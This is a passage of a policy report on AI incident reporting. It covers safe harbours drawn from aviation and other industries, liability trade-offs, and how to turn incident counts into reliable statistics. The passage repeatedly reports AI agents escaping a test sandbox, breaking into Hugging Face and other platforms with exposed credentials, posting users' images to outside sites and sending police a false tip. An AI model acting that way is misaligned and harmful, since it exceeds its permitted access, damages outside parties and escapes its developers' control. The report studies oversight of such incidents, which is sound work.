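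Some other federal protections still apply only to information submitted voluntarily. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 exempts certain information about critical infrastructure from release and restricts its use in civil suits, unless an agency used legal power to obtain it. A new duty to report could therefore remove a protection companies now have, unless Congress replaces it.

Congress can protect reported information with a single sentence of legislation. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June deems certain information submitted to the Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission "voluntarily shared", exempts it from public-records law, and limits what officials may use it for. The same wording would work for compulsory incident reports, even though they are not voluntary.

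### What NASA promises pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no routine way of warning TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. According to Wei and Heim, the system has received more than 2 million reports since then.

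A pilot who files a report gives a name and telephone number on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts can call the pilot with questions, which they couldn't do in a fully anonymous system. They then return the strip as proof of filing and keep no record of the name, so the report is confidential at first and anonymous later. Because NASA no longer has the name, it can publish the account, and the system doesn't need an exemption from public-records law to protect the pilot.

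FAA rules also bar the agency from using the report, or anything derived from it, to punish the pilot. The FAA may still learn of the violation from another source, such as radar. In that case it can record a violation but will waive the fine or suspension if the pilot meets these conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
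- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it

Accidents and crimes are outside the system altogether. NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the name attached.

These terms would need changes to suit AI developers. Developers almost never intend for an agent to escape, so a rule that denied protection only for deliberate violations would exclude almost none of them. A better test would be how much care the developer took. Another difference is that NASA's system protects individuals, while the state AI laws require companies to report.

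The FAA's separate programme for airlines is a closer model. An airline that discovers its own violation can avoid a fine if it tells the FAA promptly, before the agency finds out another way, stops the violation at once, and agrees a lasting fix. An AI version could require a developer to suspend the agents involved and preserve their logs in return for officials waiving the penalty.

### Compulsory and non-punitive in Europe

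EU Regulation 376/2014 shows that a duty to report can coexist with protection from punishment. Pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and certain others must report listed kinds of event within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. They can report anything else voluntarily, with the same protection. An employer that receives a mandatory report has another 72 hours to tell the authority.

Governments may not bring proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent breach that they know about only from a report. Employers may not punish staff for what they learn from a report. Authorities and companies may use the reports only to maintain or improve safety, not to assign blame or liability.

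The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or cases where someone shows a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional responsibility, with serious consequences. National criminal law still applies, so a prosecutor in a country where careless flying is a crime may have more freedom than the rest of the regulation suggests.

The regulation also requires follow-up. When a report reveals a safety risk, the company normally has 30 days to send the authority its preliminary analysis and three months to send the final one. If an AI law set the same deadlines, an agency would receive a detailed account of the cause, and the same ban on attributing blame would give engineers less reason to leave out their own mistakes.

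### Nine industries

Wei and Heim examined nine American industries, including aviation. Eight of them have official or industry reporting systems as well as independent databases.

| Industry | Example of a reporting arrangement |
|---|---|
| Aviation | At least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different jobs, alongside compulsory accident reports |
| Nuclear power | Separate international systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors |
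| Rail | A confidential system for close calls, also run by NASA |
| Pharmaceuticals | One federal system, MedWatch, with different forms for different reporters |
| Pesticides | A network of farm workers, doctors, laboratories, poison centres and government agencies |
| Cybersecurity | Compulsory notices of data breaches to state attorneys general |
| Dams | A database that combines government, engineering and private records |
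| Workplace safety | Compulsory reports of deaths and serious injuries from employers |
| Healthcare | Compulsory reports of severe incidents from hospitals to state agencies |

In these industries, agencies without enforcement powers tend to run the non-punitive systems. Regulators may not want some reports, because a long list of accidents can make them look bad. Wei and Heim also found that most compulsory systems for companies are open or confidential. Anonymity is more useful to individuals, although some fear reprisals even when nobody else knows who they are.

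Frontier developers could hardly report incidents anonymously. There are only about ten large ones, so a few details about the model or the test would often identify the company. An engineer at one of them might have a better chance of staying anonymous, at least if dozens of colleagues also knew about the incident.

The rail system suggests that copying NASA's successful scheme closely may not be enough. NASA also ran the rail system, with similar promises, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads had joined by 2022, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. Workers could not use it unless their employer took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. The FAA also runs some of its programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

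Some state cybersecurity laws excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data. Kesari's study found that companies used this exemption to avoid reporting even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. A safe harbour with vague conditions could also let companies avoid reporting, since a company's own lawyers will be the first to decide whether it qualifies.

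A serious failure of protection involved medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration let some manufacturers report well-known problems in periodic summaries instead of one by one. This saved work for the agency and the manufacturers, but the summaries did not appear in the agency's public database. Kaiser Health News reported in 2019 that the database had 84 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports had gone into the summaries. A surgeon who checked the database would have thought staplers rarely failed.

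The agency ended the programme that year and released the old data. It had known about the malfunctions all along, so requiring more reports would not have helped surgeons. California's reports on AI will also be confidential, so if a popular model keeps causing problems, its users will depend on officials to warn them.

### Who gets the 12 months of leniency?

On 13 November 2026, the White House task force recommended at least 12 months of leniency after cyber incidents, but accounts differ on which companies it meant to help. Shorouk News, relaying Bloomberg's account from an unnamed official, says the aim was to get AI companies to report serious security incidents. Uren (2026), in *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*, quotes the task force's statement and describes relief for organisations that fall victim to AI-powered attacks. The statement is better evidence than the unnamed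 official's account, and Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, also interprets it as relief for victims.

On that reading, the leniency would have covered Hugging Face after the July break-in but not OpenAI, whose agents carried it out. An AI developer would benefit only when it was the victim, for instance if somebody used AI to steal its model weights. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* also describes two separate items at the meeting, one on how to get banks, energy companies and other critical services to report attacks "without fear of legal consequences" and another on standards for reports from AI developers.

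Uren thinks the leniency makes sense in the short term, because it would be perverse to punish a victim for defences that were adequate a year ago. But the leniency is only a recommendation about how agencies use their discretion, and it doesn't protect companies against customers who sue or against state attorneys general. A company that reports under it also has to trust that no agency will change its mind after the 12 months.

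The same officials have sent AI developers mixed signals. Shorouk News reports that days after AI companies signed the September accord, the Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman attended the November meeting, prepared the way for legal action against them over product safety. A cautious lawyer would probably give the commission's action more weight than a non-binding appeal for leniency.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives firmer protection to companies that exchange information about digital threats with each other and the government, but CNA reported in November that it was due to expire in December. The Act covers technical signs of an attack, such as malicious code, so it would protect only part of a report on why a developer's own AI agent misbehaved.

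### India and GovAI's pilots

In January 2025, a draft from an expert committee in India advised that a national database of AI incidents should not begin as a tool for penalising those who report, and should focus on reducing harm. The information technology ministry's AI governance guidelines, published that November, recommend a national database.

The separation is incomplete, because other Indian laws still apply to the same events. Since 2022, organisations have had to report many kinds of cyber incident, including attacks on AI systems, to the national computer emergency team within six hours. Those that fail to do so can face a fine or up to a year in prison. India's data protection act also allows fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees for poor security that leads to a breach of personal data. A developer could therefore report an incident candidly to the database and still be fined for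 it by another authority.

GovAI's proposal to pilot safe harbours is more cautious, which seems sensible when the evidence comes mostly from other industries. The pilot would need a measure of success besides the number of reports, which could rise because agents are causing more incidents. Officials could check whether developers report sooner after detection and more often admit to organisational mistakes such as the uncleared passwords. They could start with near misses, because no victim would lose compensation.

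### Does immunity shield negligence?

The main objection to a safe harbour is that a careless company could escape penalties by reporting its own violations. Southwest Airlines came close to doing so in 2007. It told the FAA, under the programme for airlines, that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks. It should then have grounded them, but it kept them in service for more than 1,400 flights, and government investigators later found that an FAA supervisor had knowingly allowed this. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

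The case supports making protection conditional and having someone independent of both the company and its regulator check that the conditions are met. It is weaker evidence against safe harbours in general, because the airline lost its protection once the facts came out, although they came out only through whistleblowers.

Broader immunity is harder to defend. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes an approach that would protect companies from liability in exchange for outside audits and public disclosures. In principle this encourages full openness, but it shifts the losses from an accident to the victim. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, from the American privacy group EPIC, criticizes a Senate bill that would limit both the liability of large technology firms and the states' power to act against them. EPIC calls the bill dangerous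 at a time when AI is uncovering software flaws much faster. This objection is weaker against a rule that protects only the report.

A common reply to the objection is to exclude reckless conduct from protection, as the European aviation rule does. This works when a profession has settled standards, because an investigator can compare what a pilot did with what any competent pilot would have done. AI developers have few such standards. Most people would call a company careless if it left a test machine connected to the internet through a misunderstanding. Doing so again after a model had escaped would look reckless, but a court would have little precedent to go on.

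The other approach is to protect the report but not the underlying facts. Congress did this in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which provides for mandatory reports. Courts may not admit these reports as evidence, and plaintiffs may not demand them or drafts created only to prepare them. The Act does not protect the company's logs, emails and other ordinary records. Regulators generally may not base enforcement on information they obtained only from the report.

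A simple calculation shows why this can be enough. Suppose an incident would cost a developer $20 million in damages if a victim brought a claim, and there is a 30% chance of that even if the developer says nothing. Suppose too that a developer caught hiding an incident pays California's maximum of $1 million. The expected cost of silence is:

0.3 × ($20 million + $1 million) = $6.3 million

If the report is protected and the chance of a claim stays at 30%, reporting costs 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million, which is slightly less than silence. If officials pass the report on and the chance of a claim doubles to 60%, reporting costs $12 million. The penalty for hiding the incident would then have to rise from $1 million to $20 million for reporting to cost no more than silence. The developer remains liable for the harm in every case.

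This arrangement is weak because victims can ask for the logs only if they know that something happened. The Philadelphia police did not know that an AI had sent them a false tip until Anthropic told them. If a developer had to tell only a regulator, and the regulator had to keep the report secret, protecting the report would in practice give the developer immunity for the incident. A law that protects reports should therefore also require developers to send the people affected a plain notice of what happened, without the analysis of who was at fault.

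Companies may also try to claim the protection for ordinary records. A 2005 federal law lets American hospitals share their analysis of medical errors with specialist safety organisations, and generally keeps that analysis, but not patients' medical records, out of court. A Florida hospital argued that the law also covered incident reports that the state required it to keep, but the Florida Supreme Court rejected this in 2017. AI developers would be similarly tempted to label a log as part of a safety report, so the law should list the records that the protection doesn't cover, starting with those of the agent's actions and the alerts that staff received.

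## From incident reports to statistics

The number of incident reports an agency receives depends on how many events happened, how many of them developers noticed, and how many of those they reported:

reports = events × share detected × share reported

Suppose AI agents broke into 100 outside systems last year. Developers detected 40% of the break-ins and reported half of those, so the agency received 100 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 reports. This year there are 80 break-ins, but better monitoring catches 70% of them, and a new law gets developers to report 90% of what they catch. The agency now receives 80 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50 reports. Reported break-ins have more than doubled, even though actual break-ins fell by a fifth.

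The share of incidents detected probably jumped in the summer of 2026. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. A monthly chart of disclosures would show a surge that summer and autumn, even though some of the incidents, such as Google's, happened in the spring.

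An agency could estimate the total number of events from its reports if it knew what share of events developers detect and what share of those they report. If developers detect and report 20% of all events, 20 reports imply 100 events. If the agency knows only that the figure is between 10% and 40%, the same 20 reports could imply between 50 and 200 events. Auditors could estimate the share detected by staging harmless unauthorised actions on a developer's systems and counting how many its monitors catch. The share reported is harder to estimate, because only the company knows which events it detected but did not report.

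### Four problems with raw counts

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an event must pass to enter a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The report then has to reach the database and be accepted as within its scope. The pass rates multiply, so even if 80% of events passed each filter, only 26% (0.8^6) would pass all six.

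They identify four problems with raw counts and propose a remedy for each.

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Analysts define and count incidents differently | Fix the question in advance: who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts, and over what period |
| A count cannot distinguish a more dangerous system from a more widely used one | Estimate harm and exposure separately |
| Missing data look like an absence of harm | Grade the evidence, use indirect measures, and decline to answer if the evidence is too weak |
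| Totals are sensitive to reporting bias | Compare two periods, so that a constant bias cancels out |

A well-defined question about break-ins by agents might be "In how many of frontier developers' agent runs each calendar year did an agent act without permission on an outsider's computer?" Two analysts could still disagree about the answer, but they would be counting the same thing.

Comparing periods works only if the bias is constant. If developers had detected and reported 20% of break-ins in both years of the example, reports would have fallen from 20 to 16, matching the true drop of a fifth. But the share they detected and reported rose from 20% to 63%. New reporting laws are meant to raise that share, so comparing the years before and after one takes effect is especially unreliable.

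The most important remedy is to separate harm from exposure, meaning the opportunity for harm to occur. Mengesha and colleagues tried this on conversations in which Americans ask chatbots for support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of these conversations tripled over the same period, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with such responses fell from about 60% to 33%. They class this combination of a rising number and a falling share as "mitigating".

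This result depends heavily on figures from one company, OpenAI, which had published how often versions of ChatGPT gave undesired responses in difficult conversations about suicide. Mengesha and colleagues applied approximate shares based on those figures to every chatbot and multiplied them by exposure to calculate harm, so the improvement per conversation is essentially OpenAI's own figure averaged over each year. After allowing for uncertainty, they estimated a 59% probability that the trend was "mitigating", 32% that it was unclassifiable, and 10% that chatbots were becoming more harmful per conversation.

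### Users, queries or agent-hours

A rate needs a denominator, and the best one depends on the harm.

| Denominator | Suits | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Harm to people who talk to a chatbot | One person may ask a single question while another runs hundreds of agents |
| Queries | Wrong or dangerous answers | A query may need one short reply or hours of work by an agent |
| Agent-hours | Unauthorised actions by agents | A faster model does more in an hour |

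Suppose one developer reports ten break-ins in 5 million agent-hours and another reports four in 1 million. The first has more break-ins, but its rate is two per million hours and the second's is four.

For break-ins, the agency should ask for all agent-hours, including those from internal tests and from agents that aren't allowed to use the internet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a sandbox with no internet access, so a rate based only on agents allowed to use the internet would have counted the attack but not the hours those agents ran.

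Developers would have to report these figures too, because outsiders can't see them. Without them, researchers have to use rough substitutes. For incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured exposure by counting the "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given deepfake software. Stars reflect programmers' interest in a tool, but not how many fakes people make with it. Published figures on chatbot users are better, but they leave out everything developers run internally, where the best-known incidents of 2026 began.

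California's incident form and quarterly return include none of these denominators. Reporting agent-hours would take developers little effort if they already measure them to manage their computing. They might object that the figure reveals how quickly their business is growing. That is a reason for the agency to keep each developer's figure confidential and publish only a rate for the industry.

Some harms would still lack a good denominator. Matias and Zhang point out that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are poorly placed to observe incidents involving them. These developers also can't count the hours those models run. Attempts at deliberate misuse are hard to count because attackers don't declare them and failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

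### What counts as one event

The Hugging Face breach was one failed evaluation, but OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) reports that it affected at least five online platforms. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had found exposed credentials belonging to users of several services. A statistician could correctly record the breach as one evaluation, five platforms, about 700 agents or more than 17,000 actions, depending on the unit.

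Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's open problems whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model across many separate deployments. The answer partly depends on the purpose. Someone trying to prevent failures wants to know how many distinct faults there were, while someone measuring harm wants to know how many people or organisations were harmed.

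An agency can serve both purposes by treating each underlying fault as one incident and recording the number of occurrences and victims under it. If a faulty update made a coding agent delete files at 200 companies, that would be one incident with 200 occurrences. If the developer announced a fix and the deletions resumed a month later, the agency could open a second incident, because the failed fix is a new fault. Rates should be calculated from occurrences, since twice as many agent-hours tend to produce twice as many deletions but not twice as many faulty updates.

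The AI Incident Database already has a rule for grouping cases. Its page for the Hugging Face breach, *Incident 1604*, explains that the database records a "variant", a case with the same causes, harms and AI system as an earlier one, under the first incident. The page also links to another incident that covers 53 instances of OpenAI's agents posting ChatGPT users' images to outside websites. A count of the database's entries is therefore closer to a count of faults than of occurrences.

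Changing a definition can also create a false trend. Suppose California widens its definition of a reportable incident, as the governor's panel has proposed, and its count rises from 2 in one year to 40 in the next. Readers can't tell how much of the increase comes from the new definition unless the state also publishes how many incidents would have qualified under the old one. It should do so for at least the first year.

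California has dealt with this in its crime figures. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Releases California Criminal Justice Statistical Reports for 2025*, police forces are moving to a more detailed recording system at different speeds. In the meantime, the department accepts data from both the old and new systems, has kept the same format for its annual reports, and includes a section on the data's known limitations.

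### Public databases and mandatory returns

Most published totals of AI incidents come from news stories. Volunteers submit stories to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include. The OECD's monitor is automated. Language models classify clusters of articles from a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

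The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026, up from about 17,629 in mid-September, when its newest entries were eight weeks older. The AI Incident Database is much smaller. Its numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July, and its *Chatbot developers* page lists an incident numbered 1783.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | California's self-driving car returns |
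|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Mostly news stories submitted by volunteers | News stories gathered and classified by software | Companies testing the cars, which must report by law |
| Size | Numbering has reached at least 1783 | About 18,935 incidents and hazards | Up to 22 collisions a month |
| Exposure figure | None | None | Miles driven |
| Main weakness | Reflects what contributors and editors look for | Duplicates, and forecasts counted as hazards | One state and one technology |

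The OECD's total is more than ten times as large partly because it includes hazards, which made up 37% of its entries when Mengesha and colleagues checked. Many of these hazards involve no action by an AI system. They include a German official's forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development in September, the monitor recorded two hazards on the same day.

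Duplicates increase the total further. The monitor has at least six entries for the Hugging Face breach:

- 20 July: *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), which does not name OpenAI
- 21 July: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026)
- 25 July: *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026)
- 28 July: the entry that mentions four other platforms
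- 6 August: *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026)
- 23 August: *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), which merges the breach with incidents at Meta and Anthropic

Mengesha and colleagues explain that the monitor processes news in four-day windows, so later articles about an old event can create a new entry. That can't be the whole explanation here, because the first two entries are a day apart. Perhaps the software didn't connect Hugging Face's unnamed attacker with OpenAI's admission.

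Duplicate entries and articles about a problem in general can greatly inflate both the number of incidents and their apparent growth. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but its editors' interests affect what it contains. It added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than 2 million people. Atherton (2026), one of the database's editors, explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that he had noticed reports of fake election videos there and searched for earlier cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Another problem is that incidents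 can be added years after they happen, and the same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021.

Journalists still tend to look for a trend in incident counts. TIME linked a rise in deepfake incidents to improving tools, which is plausible, but the count can't establish it. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post on the database's website that called deepfake fraud a "default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

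Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where a news-based count of incidents can be checked against a compulsory one. Companies that test them on California's roads must report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the news-based AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two counts was 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.20.

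The mismatch is partly because the database also includes some crashes outside California and some involving Teslas with a human driver in charge. But a count based on news reports that barely tracks collisions on public roads is unlikely to be better at tracking incidents involving AI agents inside a company's network, where reporters can't see them.

The mileage returns were also useful, because incident rates can't be calculated without them. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database's monthly incident count was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer.

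News databases are still useful because they can include events that companies did not report or that no law covers. They are better as a check on mandatory returns than as a substitute for them.

### Estimating what nobody reported

Two incomplete lists of the same events can give an estimate of how many are missing from both. Epidemiologists call the method capture-recapture, after a way of counting wild animals. Suppose developers report 40 incidents to an agency, outsiders such as victims and journalists report 30, and 12 incidents appear on both lists:

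estimated events = (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

Developers reported 40 incidents, and outsiders found 30. Twelve incidents were on both lists, so developers reported 40% of those that outsiders found. If they also reported 40% of all incidents, the total was 100. The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, so about 42 would be on neither list.

The method assumes that incidents on the outsiders' list are no more likely than others to be on the developers' list. This is doubtful, because companies are more likely to report an incident they expect to become public anyway.

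In that case the estimate is too low. Developers reported 28 incidents that outsiders had not found. At a reporting rate of 40%, those 28 reports represent 70 incidents, and adding the 30 that outsiders found gives the estimate of 100. But if developers report only 20% of the incidents that outsiders miss, the 28 reports represent 140 incidents and the true total is 170.

The outsiders' list must also include only reports that did not originate with the developer. Hugging Face disclosed its breach before OpenAI took responsibility, so that case belongs on the list. The public learned of the visa applications from Anthropic, so adding the resulting news stories would create a match that provides no information about unreported incidents. Counting many such stories would lower the estimate further.

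Poor matching pushes the estimate up. If vague descriptions led the agency to miss 3 of the 12 matches, it would estimate 40 × 30 ÷ 9, or 133. The estimate is also unstable when there are few reports. With 10 developer reports and 6 outside reports, it is 20 if there are 3 matches and 30 if there are 2. For rare incidents it would be safer to publish the number of different incidents on the two lists as a minimum, and to describe the estimate as rough.

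Because developers' reports are confidential, usually only the agency can match the two lists. It needs enough detail in both, such as dates, the model and the victim, to tell whether two reports describe the same incident.

### When a total identifies a company

Statistical agencies normally protect the confidentiality of the companies they survey by publishing only totals. This works for industries with many firms, such as shoe shops, but less well for one with about ten large developers, some of which may report nothing. If an annual report gives a total of one incident, involving an agent and a hospital, anyone who follows the news may be able to name the company.

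Competitors can learn more than the public from a published total because they know their own figures. Suppose developers A, B and C report 50, 30 and 2 near misses, and the agency publishes only the total of 82. B can subtract its own 30 and work out that A had at most 52, which is only 4% above A's actual figure.

The standard test for this is to subtract the two largest contributions from the total and withhold the total if the remainder is less than a set percentage of the largest contribution. Here, the remainder is 82 − 50 − 30 = 2. With a limit of 10%, it would need to be at least 5, so the agency would withhold the total. The same test applies to totals of training compute or agent-hours, where one company might easily account for half.

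Withholding a figure may not be enough to keep it secret. If a table shows nine incidents in total and seven cyberattacks, readers can work out that the withheld figure for weapons, the only other category, is two. The agency has to withhold another figure or merge the rows.

Readers can also uncover protected information by combining statistics from several agencies. California, New York and Illinois will often receive reports of the same incident. If one state published totals by type and another by month, a reader could combine them to narrow down which developer was involved. Illinois will also publish the names of registered large developers, so the list of candidates will be short. The states would need to agree in advance on which figures to publish.

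Agencies can reduce the risk by reporting ranges, merging categories or combining several years of data. Each method makes the figures less useful, and with so few companies, the rules may leave little more than a total.

Legislators could decide instead that some counts should be public. California has posted collision reports that name the companies testing self-driving cars. For AI, it might be reasonable to name the developer when an incident has harmed or reached outsiders, who should know about it anyway, and to keep internal near misses confidential. This would discourage candid reporting less than publishing everything would.

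### California's first annual report

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the last report, according to the text at Counsel Stack. Under the act, the report may not include information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The state's register of official reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the legislature as the recipient and 1 January as the first due date.

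The report may contain very few incidents, or none. Legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, and state officials decided that the year's most famous breach did not qualify. A count of zero would mean only that no incident the office reviewed met the definition, but readers could easily take it to mean that the year passed without serious trouble.

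The office can prevent that misreading by publishing a little more than the total. Nothing in the duty appears to stop it from adding context of this kind:

| What it could publish | Why it would help | Risk of identifying a company |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received from developers and from the public, shown separately | Shows whether anyone is using the system | Low |
| Number reviewed, and number that met the definition | Distinguishes no reports from no qualifying reports | Low, unless only one or two qualified |
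| Number of developers the office believes the act covers | Gives readers an idea of how many could have reported | Low |
| Occurrences and organisations affected, in ranges | Distinguishes one large incident from many small ones | Moderate |
| Its reasons for deciding that an incident did not qualify | Shows developers and legislators where the line is | Low for incidents already public, such as the Hugging Face breach |

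The number of incidents reviewed in a year can differ from the number that occurred. If a developer reports an incident in December and the office reviews it in February, the incident will appear in the following year's count. A backlog would therefore understate incidents in one year and overstate them in the next, so the report should also give the year each incident happened, if that doesn't identify anyone.

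The office may also have the data for a two-source estimate, because its portal takes reports from the public as well as from developers. Starting on the same date, the attorney general must publish a separate yearly summary of whistleblowers' reports, according to ZwillGen, and those reports could serve as a third list if the law allows the two offices to compare them. The numbers will probably be too small for an estimate in the first year, but the office could at least state how many incidents it learned of only from outsiders. Even two or three such incidents would be good evidence that developers had missed or withheld something.

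It can't publish an incident rate, because developers don't have to give it a denominator. It could ask them to volunteer their agent-hours for 2027 in time for the second report. It should also state its counting rule in the first report, because readers will compare every later total with its total.
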